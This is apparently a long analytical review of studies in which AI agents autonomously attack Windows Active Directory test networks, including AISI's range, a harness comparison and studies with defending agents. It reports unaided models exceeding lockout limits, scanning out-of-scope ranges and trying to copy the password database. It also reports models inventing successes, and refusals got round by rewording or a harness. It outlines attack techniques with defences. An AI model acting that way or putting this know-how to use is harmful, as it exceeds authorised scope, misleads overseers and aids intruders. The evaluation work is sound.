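AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### How much twelve successes out of twelve can show

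GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes in this range, even though it succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². A standard 95% interval excludes rates that would produce this result less than 2.5% of the time. Solving p¹² = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.735, so the model's true success rate is probably above about 73%.

The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes gives a lower limit of about 72%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce the limit to about 62%. That would be too harsh, since the fault was unrelated to the model, but even 62% is far above what the evidence from The Last Ones supports for April's models.

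These results largely answer Happe's concern about consistency, at least for this one network.

However, the interval only accounts for chance variation between runs. All 23 completed runs of the two Astra models took place in the same range, so they tested the models against only one hardened network. If Zero Energy contains a weakness that suits these models, they may find it every time and still fail every time in a network without it. Twelve runs in twelve differently built networks would support a much broader claim, even if a few failed.

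A second network would also reduce the influence of AISI's own mistakes, which affected all 23 runs. AISI did not include models from other companies, although it expects to test them. The best results for Claude and Gemini models on domain networks therefore come from easier networks, such as GOAD and The Last Ones, and can't be compared directly with the Astra results. A Claude or Gemini model might do as well on Zero Energy, or worse.

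### What the test conditions change

AISI published a long list of caveats with the results, but some of them have little bearing on whether an agent can go from a foothold to domain control.

AISI tested versions of OpenAI's models without the safeguards that normally make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore measure what the models can do, which may be much more than a customer can get them to do. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk security help and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. Zero Energy provides no evidence about how well those limits work. The limits also help only while attackers have no other model of similar ability, such as one they can download and run themselves.

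Automated endpoint protection ran on the machines, but no security team read or responded to its alerts. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, long enough to cover a night shift and most of a working day. Results from this range can't show whether defenders would have noticed the agent, or whether it could have continued after someone reset an account or disconnected a server. This is the most serious limit on applying the results to a well-run company, though it matters less for the many organisations that have no one watching at night.

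**Credential Guard was off.** This Windows feature keeps password hashes and tickets in an isolated part of memory that even the machine's administrator can't normally read. AISI turned it off, along with the wider system it belongs to, because it worked poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This made it easier for an agent with administrative rights on a computer to collect credentials there than it would be in a company that uses the feature. Turning it on might have slowed the agents or blocked some routes. It would not have protected the hash they were looking for once they controlled the research domain's controller, because it does not cover the directory database.

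The range's machines had no updates from September 2026 or later, although GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took place in November. One of the missing updates could have closed a hole that an agent used, so the results do not show that an agent would have taken over a fully updated network. A two-month delay is common enough in practice, particularly for servers that an organisation is reluctant to restart, so the range is still a realistic target.

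**A router error gave the agents a better starting position.** AISI intended the agents to break into machines at the edge of the network first. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router instead let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services and domain controllers directly. Administrators can detect this abuse by looking for traffic that arrives from outside with an internal source address, and can prevent it by configuring the router to drop that traffic.

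Because of the error, Zero Energy is not evidence that agents can break into a network from outside. AISI accepts that the agents effectively started from assumed compromise, though without credentials. This matters fairly little for Active Directory, because an assumed-breach test deliberately grants the same kind of access, and often an ordinary account as well. The next version of the range will separately test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold inside it.

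Zero Energy is a small network with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten servers and old settings that companies accumulate. AISI acknowledges that most organisations now depend on cloud identity providers, so a network that runs entirely on its own premises is unusual. The small size gives an agent less to search and fewer ways to get lost. But most attack paths come from the kind of old servers and settings that Zero Energy lacks. A real domain with a decade of unreviewed permissions could well be easier to take over, even with 100 times as many machines.

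The agents only had to recover one hash from one domain. They did not have to steal the company's research, stay in the network for weeks or encrypt anything. Domain control usually makes those things possible, but an attacker still has to carry them out, and each gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

Some conditions could also have held the models back. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. The safest reading is that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, can take over a small and carefully built domain from inside the network if nobody responds. This does not show that it can take over any company, but it does refute the claim that an agent always needs a person to choose its next step.

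### Misconfigurations or new research

How the models succeeded matters as much as how often they did. An agent might have used an ordinary misconfiguration that the builders missed, a software bug that a later patch fixes, or a technique nobody had thought of. A new technique has no ready fix, and an organisation's monitoring may not detect it.

AISI's account suggests that new research played a large part. It describes both Astra models as doing "original and experimental security research", which AISI had never seen in its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools when the existing ones were not enough. Their work drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography, which is not needed to notice a misconfiguration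 such as a help desk being able to reset an administrator's password.

Another reason to think so is who built the range. In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits the company with designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps also makes BloodHound, and it would probably have removed any path that BloodHound could map from a network it had helped to harden. Still, a range with no planted route could contain mistakes. The router error got past the same builders and an expert review, and other errors could have too. An agent could also have used an ordinary misconfiguration for some steps and research for the rest.

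If the models did rely on new techniques, they found a way in when the graph showed none, which is what the sceptics' tools are least able to do. Running NodeZero or another scripted tool in Zero Energy would give a direct comparison.

The hardening also makes Zero Energy weaker evidence about misconfigurations. Its builders tried to remove flaws such as service accounts with poor passwords and dangerous certificate templates, so it doesn't measure how quickly an agent can find them. A model that can do experimental research should also manage those easier attacks, but this is an inference, and Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower shows that success in one range does not guarantee success in another. GOAD and The Last Ones provide better evidence about known weaknesses because both contain them by design.

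New techniques do affect how OpenAI classifies its models. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, if the model can find and exploit previously unknown bugs of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the Critical level.

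Zero Energy is a reasonable test of the second condition. The agents had an objective but no method, and AISI judged their work original. The rating seems reasonable even though the hash of a named account could be considered a fairly specific goal, because the hard part was finding a way to the hash. The network could also be considered only partly hardened because no defenders responded, but the condition does not mention an active defence. The range has little bearing on the first condition, which concerns many real systems, not one simulated network.

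Attackers outside the laboratory have so far needed less originality. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that on 24 November the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published a more urgent warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

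The two warnings are compatible, because the earlier one describes what intruders were doing with the agents they had, many of which ran on cheap open models, while the later one responds to what a stronger model can do. Removing known attack paths still protects an organisation against the first kind of attack, and it makes attacks by a more capable agent slower and more expensive. But in Zero Energy, the extra work by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of only $168.

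## Whether the model or the program around it does the work

Nobody steered the agents that took over Zero Energy, but people wrote the harness around them, and a harness can contain a lot of advice. If a human tester used to tell the agent to check the certificate templates next, and the harness now adds that advice to the prompt, a person has still directed the attack, but before the run and for every network the harness is used on.

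"Autonomous" can therefore describe a model that works out its own steps from a bare objective, or a system that runs without anyone intervening. The difference matters little to a company under attack, but it matters more for predicting future attacks. A harness full of instructions for known techniques will mostly find known misconfigurations, which administrators can fix. The harness is also easy to copy, and anyone can connect it to a model that runs on their own hardware. If the ability is mainly in the model, the model's provider can restrict who uses it.

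No experiment can remove the harness completely, so an "unaided" model in the studies below has little more than a goal and a command line.

### What NeuroSploit adds

Dos Santos ran the largest comparison, testing nine models on GOAD in his own open-source harness, NeuroSploit. The harness adds specialist instructions, stored state, a requirement for proof and limits on risky actions.

The instructions consist of 22 documents on individual Active Directory techniques and seven playbooks for longer attack chains. Each document sets out the method, the decisions to make and what counts as success. NeuroSploit first has the model map the domain, then loads only the documents that match what the model found. For example, if the map shows service accounts open to Kerberoasting, the model receives the document on Kerberoasting.

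NeuroSploit records each finding and credential in a graph outside the model, with a probability that it is real. It holds back a claim until new evidence brings the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, below a threshold. For a claim that is true with probability *p*, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and about 0.29 bits when it is 95%.

An attack chain can't continue on an unconfirmed result. If the model recovers a password, it has to log in with it before the next stage begins. A different model also reviews each finding. In one case, the main model reported that a server could impersonate any user through constrained delegation. The reviewing model rejected the claim because the server's account did not allow the variant of delegation that the attack needs.

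When a stage fails, NeuroSploit records the error and looks for another route instead of letting the model keep trying. Claude Opus 4.6 once failed to relay a login to the certificate server because it had left out a setting. NeuroSploit moved it to the attack on the other forest and later returned it to the relay, which then worked. A human supervisor would have done roughly the same for the agents that kept guessing a strong password in 2025.

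NeuroSploit enforces its limits in ordinary code, so the model cannot override them by arguing. It reads the domain's lockout policy before any password guessing, records the old value of a setting before changing it, and restricts DCSync to one unimportant account as proof. In a run with Claude Opus 4.8, these safeguards and the evidence checks were triggered 23 times and blocked something 13 times. Ten of the blocks rejected claims with insufficient evidence. The other three stopped an attempt to scan addresses outside the agreed range, a change to an account outside the scope, and a change to a delegation list whose previous value had not been recorded.

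Without the harness, Opus 4.8 exceeded the lockout limit four times, scanned three ranges outside the scope and tried to copy the whole password database. These actions are a good reason to use a harness in a paid test, whether or not it helps the agent succeed.

### The results with and without it

Each model began with an ordinary user's account and had three runs of up to eight hours each, with no human help. Dos Santos reports medians. Coverage is the share of 14 technique categories that the agent confirmed with real output. With the harness, all nine models covered 96–100% of the categories.

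Opus 4.8 compromised all three domains in 134 minutes. GPT-6 Astra was the fastest at 118 minutes and Opus 4.6 the slowest at 182. In the case studies, the attack chains that Opus 4.8 used to compromise the three domains took only 12.4, 18.7 and 14.3 minutes, so it probably spent much of the 134 minutes exploring and trying techniques it did not need. NodeZero's scripts had finished a slightly harder version of the lab in 14 minutes.

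Only the three Claude Opus models also ran unaided. They received the same account and tools, a description of the network, and an instruction to test every domain comprehensively.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques covered, with harness | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Techniques covered, unaided | 21.4% | 39.3% | 53.6% |
| Chain stages completed, with harness | 91.7% | 97.2% | 100% |
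| Chain stages completed, unaided | 8.6% | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| Reported findings that were real, with harness | 90.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% |
| Reported findings that were real, unaided | 52.9% | 60.9% | 72.0% |
| Tokens, with harness | 20.8 million | 16.4 million | 13.9 million |
| Tokens, unaided | 30.7 million | 28.2 million | 25.6 million |

The unaided models used more tokens and achieved less, so a shortage of tokens does not explain the gap. Some of the tokens went to repetition. In the longest dead end, a model spent 47 turns on a relay attack and kept leaving out the same necessary detail.

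Unaided models also reported things that had not happened. Dos Santos counts 39 cases of invented or embellished output, 35 in which a model treated an error message as a sign of success, and 30 in which it treated a credential as working because it looked right. These errors are worse than a failed command because the model bases its next steps on access it doesn't have. NeuroSploit's requirement for proof addresses this problem.

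### The flaws that unaided models left alone

Unaided Opus 4.8 did well on the best-known techniques. It mapped the domain, guessed passwords, carried out Kerberoasting and AS-REP roasting, reused stolen hashes, abused access-control lists and proved it had replication rights. It tried but did not complete attacks using relayed logins, delegation and links between database servers. It never used the flawed certificate templates, Group Policy or the trust between the forests, or looked for back doors an earlier intruder might have left.

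The two older models showed the same pattern with fewer successes. No model tried to attack certificate services in any unaided run, although GOAD contains templates with the ESC1 flaw.

The neglected flaws matter to a defender:

- **Group Policy** lets administrators apply settings to many computers at once. An account that can edit a policy can make every computer under it run a program. Domain controllers can log changes to policies, and administrators should limit editing to the accounts that administer those computers.
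- **Database links** let one database server send queries to another using a stored login. If that login has administrative rights, an intruder on the first server also controls the second. The second server's log shows unusual commands arriving over the link. Administrators can delete unused links and give the rest a login with few rights.
- **Trusts between forests** normally filter out identities that the other forest has no authority to assert. In GOAD this filtering is partly off, so an intruder who controls one forest can forge a login that carries administrator rights in the other. An outside account using rights that nobody gave it is a clear warning. Dos Santos recommends turning on filtering for the trust and checking every other trust as well.

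Dos Santos thinks models neglect these techniques because their training data contains far more about Kerberoasting than about certificates. That is plausible, but he did not measure it. A simpler explanation for at least some of the omissions is that the agent already had a way in. In GOAD, one account open to Kerberoasting also has full control of the Domain Admins group, so an agent that cracks that account's password needs no certificate.

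The instruction to test everything weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model may still treat domain control as the end of the job. The obvious test would be to close the familiar routes and leave only the certificate flaw. If unaided models then found the flaw, they had been choosing the easy route before; otherwise, they lacked either the knowledge to find it or the habit of looking.

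### Why coverage is a poor measure of who did the work

NeuroSploit's documents cover the same techniques that GOAD includes. A model given the documents in effect has a list of what to look for, while the unaided model is told only to be comprehensive. The comparison shows that a good checklist makes a model more thorough, which is useful but not very surprising. It provides little evidence about networks whose flaws are missing from the checklist.

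Covering many techniques is also different from taking control of a domain. One of the 14 techniques, looking for old back doors, does nothing to help an intruder take control. An agent that gains every password through one path has succeeded, even if it ignored ten others. A company that has paid for a full examination wants breadth, but for a criminal it is mostly wasted effort.

Dos Santos concludes that success depends mainly on the harness rather than the model, partly because all nine models scored so similarly inside it. But nearly all of them scored 100%, which left little room for differences to show, and those differences might reappear on a harder network. The nine-model comparison also has no baseline without the harness for GPT-6 Astra or the other five models from outside Anthropic, so it can't show how much the harness helped them.

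Among the three models with a baseline, the harness added 75 percentage points of coverage to Opus 4.6, 61 to Opus 4.7 and 46 to Opus 4.8. The gain shrank because the newer models covered more without the harness, and the ceiling on coverage made some decline inevitable as they improved.

The exact numbers also need caution because some of them conflict. Three runs for each of three models makes nine unaided runs, but the analysis of failures refers to 27. Nine fits the other counts better, because if 27 runs had all skipped certificates, trusts and back doors, there would be at least 81 skipped techniques, and dos Santos counts 42. He also says the harness would have caught 171 of the 193 unaided failures, or 89%, but the categories he lists as catchable add up to 123, or 64%. He built the tool, and nobody else has reproduced the benchmark. The gap between 54% and 100% is probably too large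 for such errors to eliminate, but its exact size is uncertain.

Opus 4.7 took over at least one GOAD domain in every run with Cochise, whose only help was a planner and a shared store of findings. In dos Santos's test, the same model with only a command line did not complete the proof of replication rights. The two set-ups differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the planner and the store of findings seem to have been enough for Opus 4.7 to take over a domain without a library of specialist instructions.

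### Eighteen models with no supporting software

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, introduces the Cyber Weapon Index. For the index, the firm tested nine American and nine Chinese models with as little harness as possible. Each model controlled an attacker's machine and issued one command at a time, with no menu of tools and no program to keep it on task.

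Half of the index measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software. The other half measures how far a model gets through an intrusion into a live Active Directory network, which has seven stages, from exploring the network to controlling the domain. Each model attempted the intrusion both with an employee's stolen credentials and without any. Booz Allen scored the attacks from network traffic, security logs and the domain controllers' records, so a model could not raise its score by falsely claiming success.

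| Model | Attack score | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 86 | Domain control |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 56 | Domain control |
| Grok-4.5 | 55 | Domain control |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | Moving between machines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | Obtaining credentials |
| GLM-5.2 | 47 | Domain control |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | Moving between machines |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | Initial access |

Booz Allen writes that only one of the 18 models could carry out the full attack, although the table shows four reaching domain control. Only Mythos did so reliably. It succeeded in every attempt with credentials and was the only model to succeed without them. Muse Spark, Grok and GLM succeeded occasionally.

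With only a command line, Opus 4.8 proved replication rights on GOAD in one study but only got as far as obtaining credentials in Booz Allen's network in the other. The most likely reason is that GOAD is easier, and dos Santos had also given the model a description of the network. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 also failed to gain control of the domain in Booz Allen's network, but they took over all three GOAD domains inside NeuroSploit. Both the network and the harness changed between those results, so NeuroSploit may not explain the whole difference.

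The software half of the index suggests where a better model matters most. Nearly every model did well on a flaw that Booz Allen had planted in a small program. For a real, previously unseen flaw in a large library, the report first says that all nine frontier models Booz Allen accessed through their providers scored zero. It then says that Anthropic's frontier models identified the flaw and that Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* notes that the report does not reconcile these statements. If the second statement is right, Mythos had an ability that the other models lacked, and a checklist of known flaws could not have given them that ability.

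### The harness that raised Claude Sonnet

The same report contains the most striking evidence that the harness matters. Booz Allen connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness and found that the combination "rivaled" Mythos. The firm describes the software that closed the gap for weaker models as relatively simple, and says this kind of engineering is inexpensive and widely available.

The Next Web says the harness closed a 67-point gap, which is the difference between the overall scores of Mythos (80) and Sonnet 5 (13). But half of the overall score is for finding software flaws, which the harness may not have affected. On the attack half, the original gap was 59 points. Booz Allen did not give Sonnet a new score, state the number of runs or describe the harness, so "rivaled" could mean several different things.

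A second problem is that Sonnet may have refused parts of the attack that it could have carried out. Its unaided attack score of 27 was lower than that of several much less prominent models. Booz Allen found that models can refuse a task in one setting and carry it out in another, for example when they have security tools or the request is worded differently. OpenAI's general model refused an instruction to attack stealthily, while a version tuned for security work complied. If Sonnet refused parts of the attack, a harness could have raised its score by changing how the task was presented. The report doesn't say whether this happened, but any such test should count refusals separately from failures.

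Booz Allen also had a commercial interest in a frightening result, because it announced the index together with a product for defending against autonomous attacks (Booz Allen, 2026). That is a reason to want more detail about the harness test, which is the least documented part of the report, but less of a reason to doubt the rankings, which are based on logs.

### How the updates changed the ranking

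The claim that only Mythos could finish held for about a week, until Booz Allen published an updated edition with an addendum that replaces the original rankings where noted. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, reads the revised charts as showing that GPT-6 Astra matched Mythos with full marks. Three other models still reached domain control occasionally, including GLM-5.2, which anyone can download.

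By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, still tested without supporting software. Claude Opus 5 now led the ranking and had gained full administrative control in every attempt, with and without credentials. Booz Allen counted three models with what it calls the autonomous frontier capability, up from one at the start of September.

Opus 5 finished without a harness, which is the best evidence that an elaborate one isn't necessary. Sonnet's results show that a harness may still help a weaker model succeed. The index tests every model on the firm's own network, so the result needs to be repeated on other networks. Sanabria notes that the published results omit the cost of the attacks, so readers can't tell whether the unaided models succeeded efficiently or needed many expensive retries.

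The October update also found that GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, scored 70 on the attack half. The previous best score by a Chinese model was 47. People can run GLM-5.3-Flash on their own computers, where no provider can monitor it or withdraw access. If it still falls short in some networks, the cheapest way for an attacker to improve it is to add a harness, which requires no training.

### Moving the memory out of the model

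Two other designs try to isolate one part of what a harness does. Incalmo, which Singer and colleagues presented in 2025, puts a layer of high-level actions between the model and the network. As dos Santos describes it, the model specifies a goal, and ordinary code keeps track of the machines and credentials. Incalmo is not specific to Active Directory.

For example, a model might output a request to move from a web server to a database server. The layer picks the commands, runs them and records any credentials it finds. The model does not have to remember exact command syntax or copy long hashes between prompts, which were two of the main problems in the early runs of cochise.

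The layer makes the system less flexible, because the model can request only actions that somebody has built into it. The model would struggle with a flaw that needs an action nobody anticipated. If the layer does enough of the work, the system starts to resemble NodeZero, with a model choosing the order of the scripts. It would then be fair to say that the scripts carried out the attack, although the model would still have replaced the human director who used to choose their order.

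ChainGraph, from October 2026, lets the model issue its own commands and changes only the model's memory. Dos Santos connected an ordinary coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, to a graph database. Like BloodHound's graph, ChainGraph's records who controls what, but it also records what each attack step needs and produces.

1. The agent runs a tool. A small script saves the raw output in a file and computes a digital fingerprint of it, so that nobody can later change the evidence unnoticed.
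2. The agent adds the finding to the graph and links it to the steps it makes possible.
3. The agent asks the database what it can do next and whether a path to the target now exists.
4. The database returns a short answer, and the agent chooses its next action from that without rereading everything that has happened so far.

In dos Santos's example, the attack path starts with a fallback for finding computers by name. A Windows computer that can't find a name in the usual way may ask every machine on the local network, and any of them can answer. An intruder who answers can capture a login response and guess the password from it offline. One machine answering for many names is a sign of this attack, which administrators can prevent by turning off the fallback. The path then continues through a certificate template with the ESC1 flaw to DCSync.

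The database found this seven-step path in a single query. It also ranked the choke points, the steps shared by the largest number of shortest paths. Logging in with the forged certificate ranked first and DCSync second. Dos Santos estimates that giving a model the path instead of the full record cut the text it had to read by about 98%.

A script generated the data, which had 48 nodes and 50 links, and the database found the path because the script had put it there. No agent broke into anything, so none of this tests an attack. The measurements come from single runs, and dos Santos presents them as illustrations, not as a benchmark. Whether an agent could build an accurate graph from messy tool output remains untested.

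ChainGraph's method for ranking flaws has another weakness. It takes a flaw's ordinary severity score out of ten, adds 2 if the flaw leads to the main target, and adds up to 0.6 for each step on the way. A total of 9 or more counts as critical. A flaw that starts at 7 is therefore critical if any path leads from it to the target, and every flaw in the published ranking was rated critical. The formula also gives a higher score to a path with more risky steps, although each extra step gives the attack another chance to fail. Dos Santos says the constants are a matter of policy, but a defender would need different ones to decide what to fix first.

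Both designs are sensible ways to deal with lost information, but neither provides evidence of how much of an agent's success in a Windows domain comes from better memory.

### Models that received only an objective

The newest general-purpose models, however, have succeeded with very little help. The two Astra models beat Zero Energy when given only the objective, and nobody could have written a playbook for a network with no planted route.

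Irregular found a similar jump outside Active Directory. It gave models a security objective against current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaw or set route. Success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy tasks, and from 15% to 30% on the medium ones. Those gains came with a change of model, though a better harness might still raise the medium result considerably.

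AISI's other ranges provide a rough test of how much the model itself matters. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos also finished Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it. Every attempt had the same token limit, so the extra success didn't come from a bigger budget and most likely came from the model.

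Token and time budgets still matter. Dos Santos's unaided models used only a quarter to a third of the tokens that AISI allowed and had to stop after eight hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so even that model would usually have failed under an eight-hour limit. An unaided model that explores inefficiently may need more time than a guided one, and in a short test this slowness will look like inability.

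The evidence suggests that the harness and the model can partly replace each other. A weaker model needs a program to store its findings, reject its false claims and point out what it has overlooked, while a stronger model does more of this itself. This would explain why the gap in dos Santos's results narrows with each version of Opus, and why a harness could help Sonnet so much while Opus 5 needed none. It would also mean that an attacker without access to the best models could still succeed, at least in a domain with known flaws.

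### An experiment to separate them

An experiment has to vary the model, the harness and the token budget independently to measure what each contributes. It could use three models of different strength, four harnesses, and budgets of 10, 30 and 100 million tokens. The simplest harness would offer only a command line. The second would add stored state, the third proof checks, and the fourth specialist instructions.

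That makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations, so ten runs of each would be 360 in total. Every run provides evidence about all three factors, so the comparison between harnesses would use 90 runs of each, not just the ten in a single combination. That is enough to detect a rise in success from 30% to 50% about four times in five.

The cost is manageable. NeuroSploit's run with Opus 4.8 cost about $8 per million tokens. At that price, the whole experiment would cost about $136,000 if every run used its full budget.

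The choice of networks matters as much as the number of runs. Half of the domains should contain flaws that the specialist instructions cover, and the other half should contain only flaws they don't cover. Names, passwords and the positions of the flaws should also differ between domains. The researchers should count domain control as success, record refusals separately and allow enough time for the largest budget.

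If specialist instructions help only in the domains they cover, they supply knowledge the model lacks, and defenders can predict much of what such an agent will try. If stored state and proof checks help equally in both halves, the harness improves how the model works, and fixing the flaws on a published list will give less protection. If the strongest model does as well with a bare command line as with the full harness, it no longer needs the harness, though the harness is still an easy way to make a weaker model dangerous.

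## Whether the results hold against a defended network

Most of the networks in these tests, including AISI's ranges, had nobody monitoring them. A few other studies from 2026 put a working defence in an Active Directory network, and it often detected the attack but failed to stop it.

### What a defender adds

Windows can lock an account after a set number of wrong passwords. A lockout stops further guesses and often makes the account's owner call the help desk. It therefore works against an agent that guesses quickly on live accounts, but it has no effect on offline guessing.

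A single recognised tool can trigger endpoint protection, so each extra tool an agent tries raises its risk of detection. Some products also combine evidence and automatically cut off a suspicious account or machine, which puts hasty agents at a further disadvantage.

Alerts on bursts of ticket requests also tend to catch agents that work quickly, and an agent that goes through every service account in the domain will touch any decoy among them. Speed matters less for certificates, because even a single request in someone else's name is suspicious.

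Human defenders can disable an account, reset its password or disconnect a machine. Because they take time to act, they are more likely to disrupt a long attack, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run in Zero Energy, than a quick one.

The retries that help an agent finish a long attack also give defenders more chances to investigate. With up to ten tries per step, the 32-step attack worked out earlier involves about 70 failures. If defenders have an independent 2% chance of investigating each failure, the chance they investigate at least one is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%. If the chance per failure is only 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 7%.

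A busy company may be closer to the lower figure. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study by Yang and colleagues in which security analysts received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts related to real attacks, or roughly two to 13 a day.

### NodeZero against Microsoft Defender

Prinos and Brush ran NodeZero, the scripted attacker that had taken over GOAD in 14 minutes, against Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that combines endpoint protection with automatic responses. They extended GOAD to eight machines. NodeZero attacked 20 times over nine days, and between attacks a language model chose which extra Defender policies to switch on.

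| | Events detected | Events prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model changed any policy | 96–100% | 0–3% |
| After its last change | 86–100% | 0–15% |

The defence seems to have stopped very little, and its near-total detection rate is less impressive than it looks. NodeZero carried out about 2,388 actions in the whole study, or roughly 119 per attack. The percentages for a single attack cover between 560 and 4,260 events, so most of the events can't be NodeZero's actions. If many of them are Defender's own records, a high detection rate is almost guaranteed.

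NodeZero's records give a different measure of prevention. In 15 cases, or 0.6% of its actions, a program reached a machine but something stopped it from running. Defender's records confirm 13 of these.

Both measures may understate what Defender can do. In early trials, its automatic response cut off user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero from stealing credentials or moving between machines. Several attacks in a row produced almost no results. Prinos and Brush then began clearing old alerts, releasing isolated machines and resetting risk scores between runs so they could measure the policies they were testing.

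Those early failures are good evidence that automatic containment can stop a scripted attack. However, they do not quite represent a first intrusion, because Defender was reacting partly to alerts left over from earlier attacks. A company that had not been attacked recently would have fewer such alerts.

The automatic response also accounted for about 99% of the 4,758 blocks that Defender recorded after the first policy changes. One action can trigger many blocks, so this total doesn't conflict with the small number of stopped programs. But the response was erratic, producing 111 blocks on 18 May and 991 two days later in the same lab with the same settings. When it contained an account, that account was nearly always the one NodeZero had started from.

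The lab's defences were also incomplete. Its virtual machines could not run Credential Guard, which was missing from Zero Energy too. Prinos and Brush also switched off Defender's cloud-based protection because Microsoft can change it at any time. Both researchers work for Horizon3, which makes NodeZero and benefits if commercial defences look weak. However, they are open about the early failures, which are the results least flattering to NodeZero.

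### Two ranges with and without a defender

Better evidence about language-model agents comes from two Active Directory ranges built by the company CYBER RANGES. The enterprise range has about 20 machines and one domain, and represents a technology company. The military range has about 15 machines and represents a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own forest.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues first let Claude Opus 4.6 attack both ranges with no opposition. In its better session on the enterprise range, it took over 11 of the 13 machines it had discovered in 4 hours 11 minutes. It used only default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, and exploited no software bugs. The attack on the military range took about 48 hours over several sessions.

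They then added a second agent as a defender. It had administrators' passwords, a description of the network, access to the monitoring system and a 30-minute head start.

| Range | Defender | Length of attack | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Military | None | about 48 h | 16 |
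| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

The smaller defending model, alias2-mini from Alias Robotics, the company that led the research, made almost no difference on the enterprise range. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker needed roughly three times as long but still took the domain. Opus 4.6 had changed the domain's passwords but not the factory password of the monitoring system, and that system's logs contained the new passwords. The remedy is to change default passwords on security tools, keep secrets out of logs and protect the monitoring servers as Tier 0.

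On the military range, the Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it everywhere that mattered 16 minutes later. Comparing this with the undefended attack is unfair because that attack had seven times as long. The first undefended session, in which the attacker took three machines in about four hours, is a fairer comparison. When the smaller model defended, the attacker took no machines, but the model deserves little credit. It put firewall rules on its own machine by mistake, and the attacker failed mainly because the range already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

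### Five imitated hacking groups

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 20 experiments on the same two ranges in *Synthetic APTs* (June 2026). They instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five known hacking groups: APT28, APT29 and Sandworm from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus from North Korea. Each imitation attacked each range twice, once against each defending model, for about five and a half hours. The table shows how many machines each imitation compromised.

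| Group imitated | Enterprise, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Sandworm | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten enterprise experiments as compromises and all ten military ones as successful defences or stalemates, but the split is slightly less clear than that. By their definition, a compromise requires domain-level rights or control of at least three machines. On the enterprise range, they count the Sandworm imitation's attack on the Opus defender as a compromise, although it took only two firewalls and the defender had already changed the domain's passwords. The same imitation also took two machines on the military range, after the defender's session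 had ended, and they count that result as a defence.

Attackers can also compromise machines without controlling the domain. Judging by the descriptions of the runs, they controlled the domain in all five enterprise experiments when alias2-mini was defending, but in only two of the five when Opus 4.6 was. A good defender therefore changed the most important result in Active Directory, even though it lost machines every time.

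Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the ranges to network layout. The military range divides its machines into isolated segments behind firewalls and gateways. The researchers describe the enterprise range as flat, but it has seven segments. It also had factory passwords on its firewalls and security tools. In eight of the ten enterprise experiments, the attacker used a factory password to take over the program that defenders use to manage their machines. The researchers call changing these passwords the most effective defensive action in the study.

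More attacks on these two ranges wouldn't distinguish the effect of segmentation from that of default passwords, because the ranges differ in both. Separating the effects would require changing only the passwords on the enterprise range and only the layout of the military range. Until someone does this, both explanations are reasonable, and defenders can act on both.

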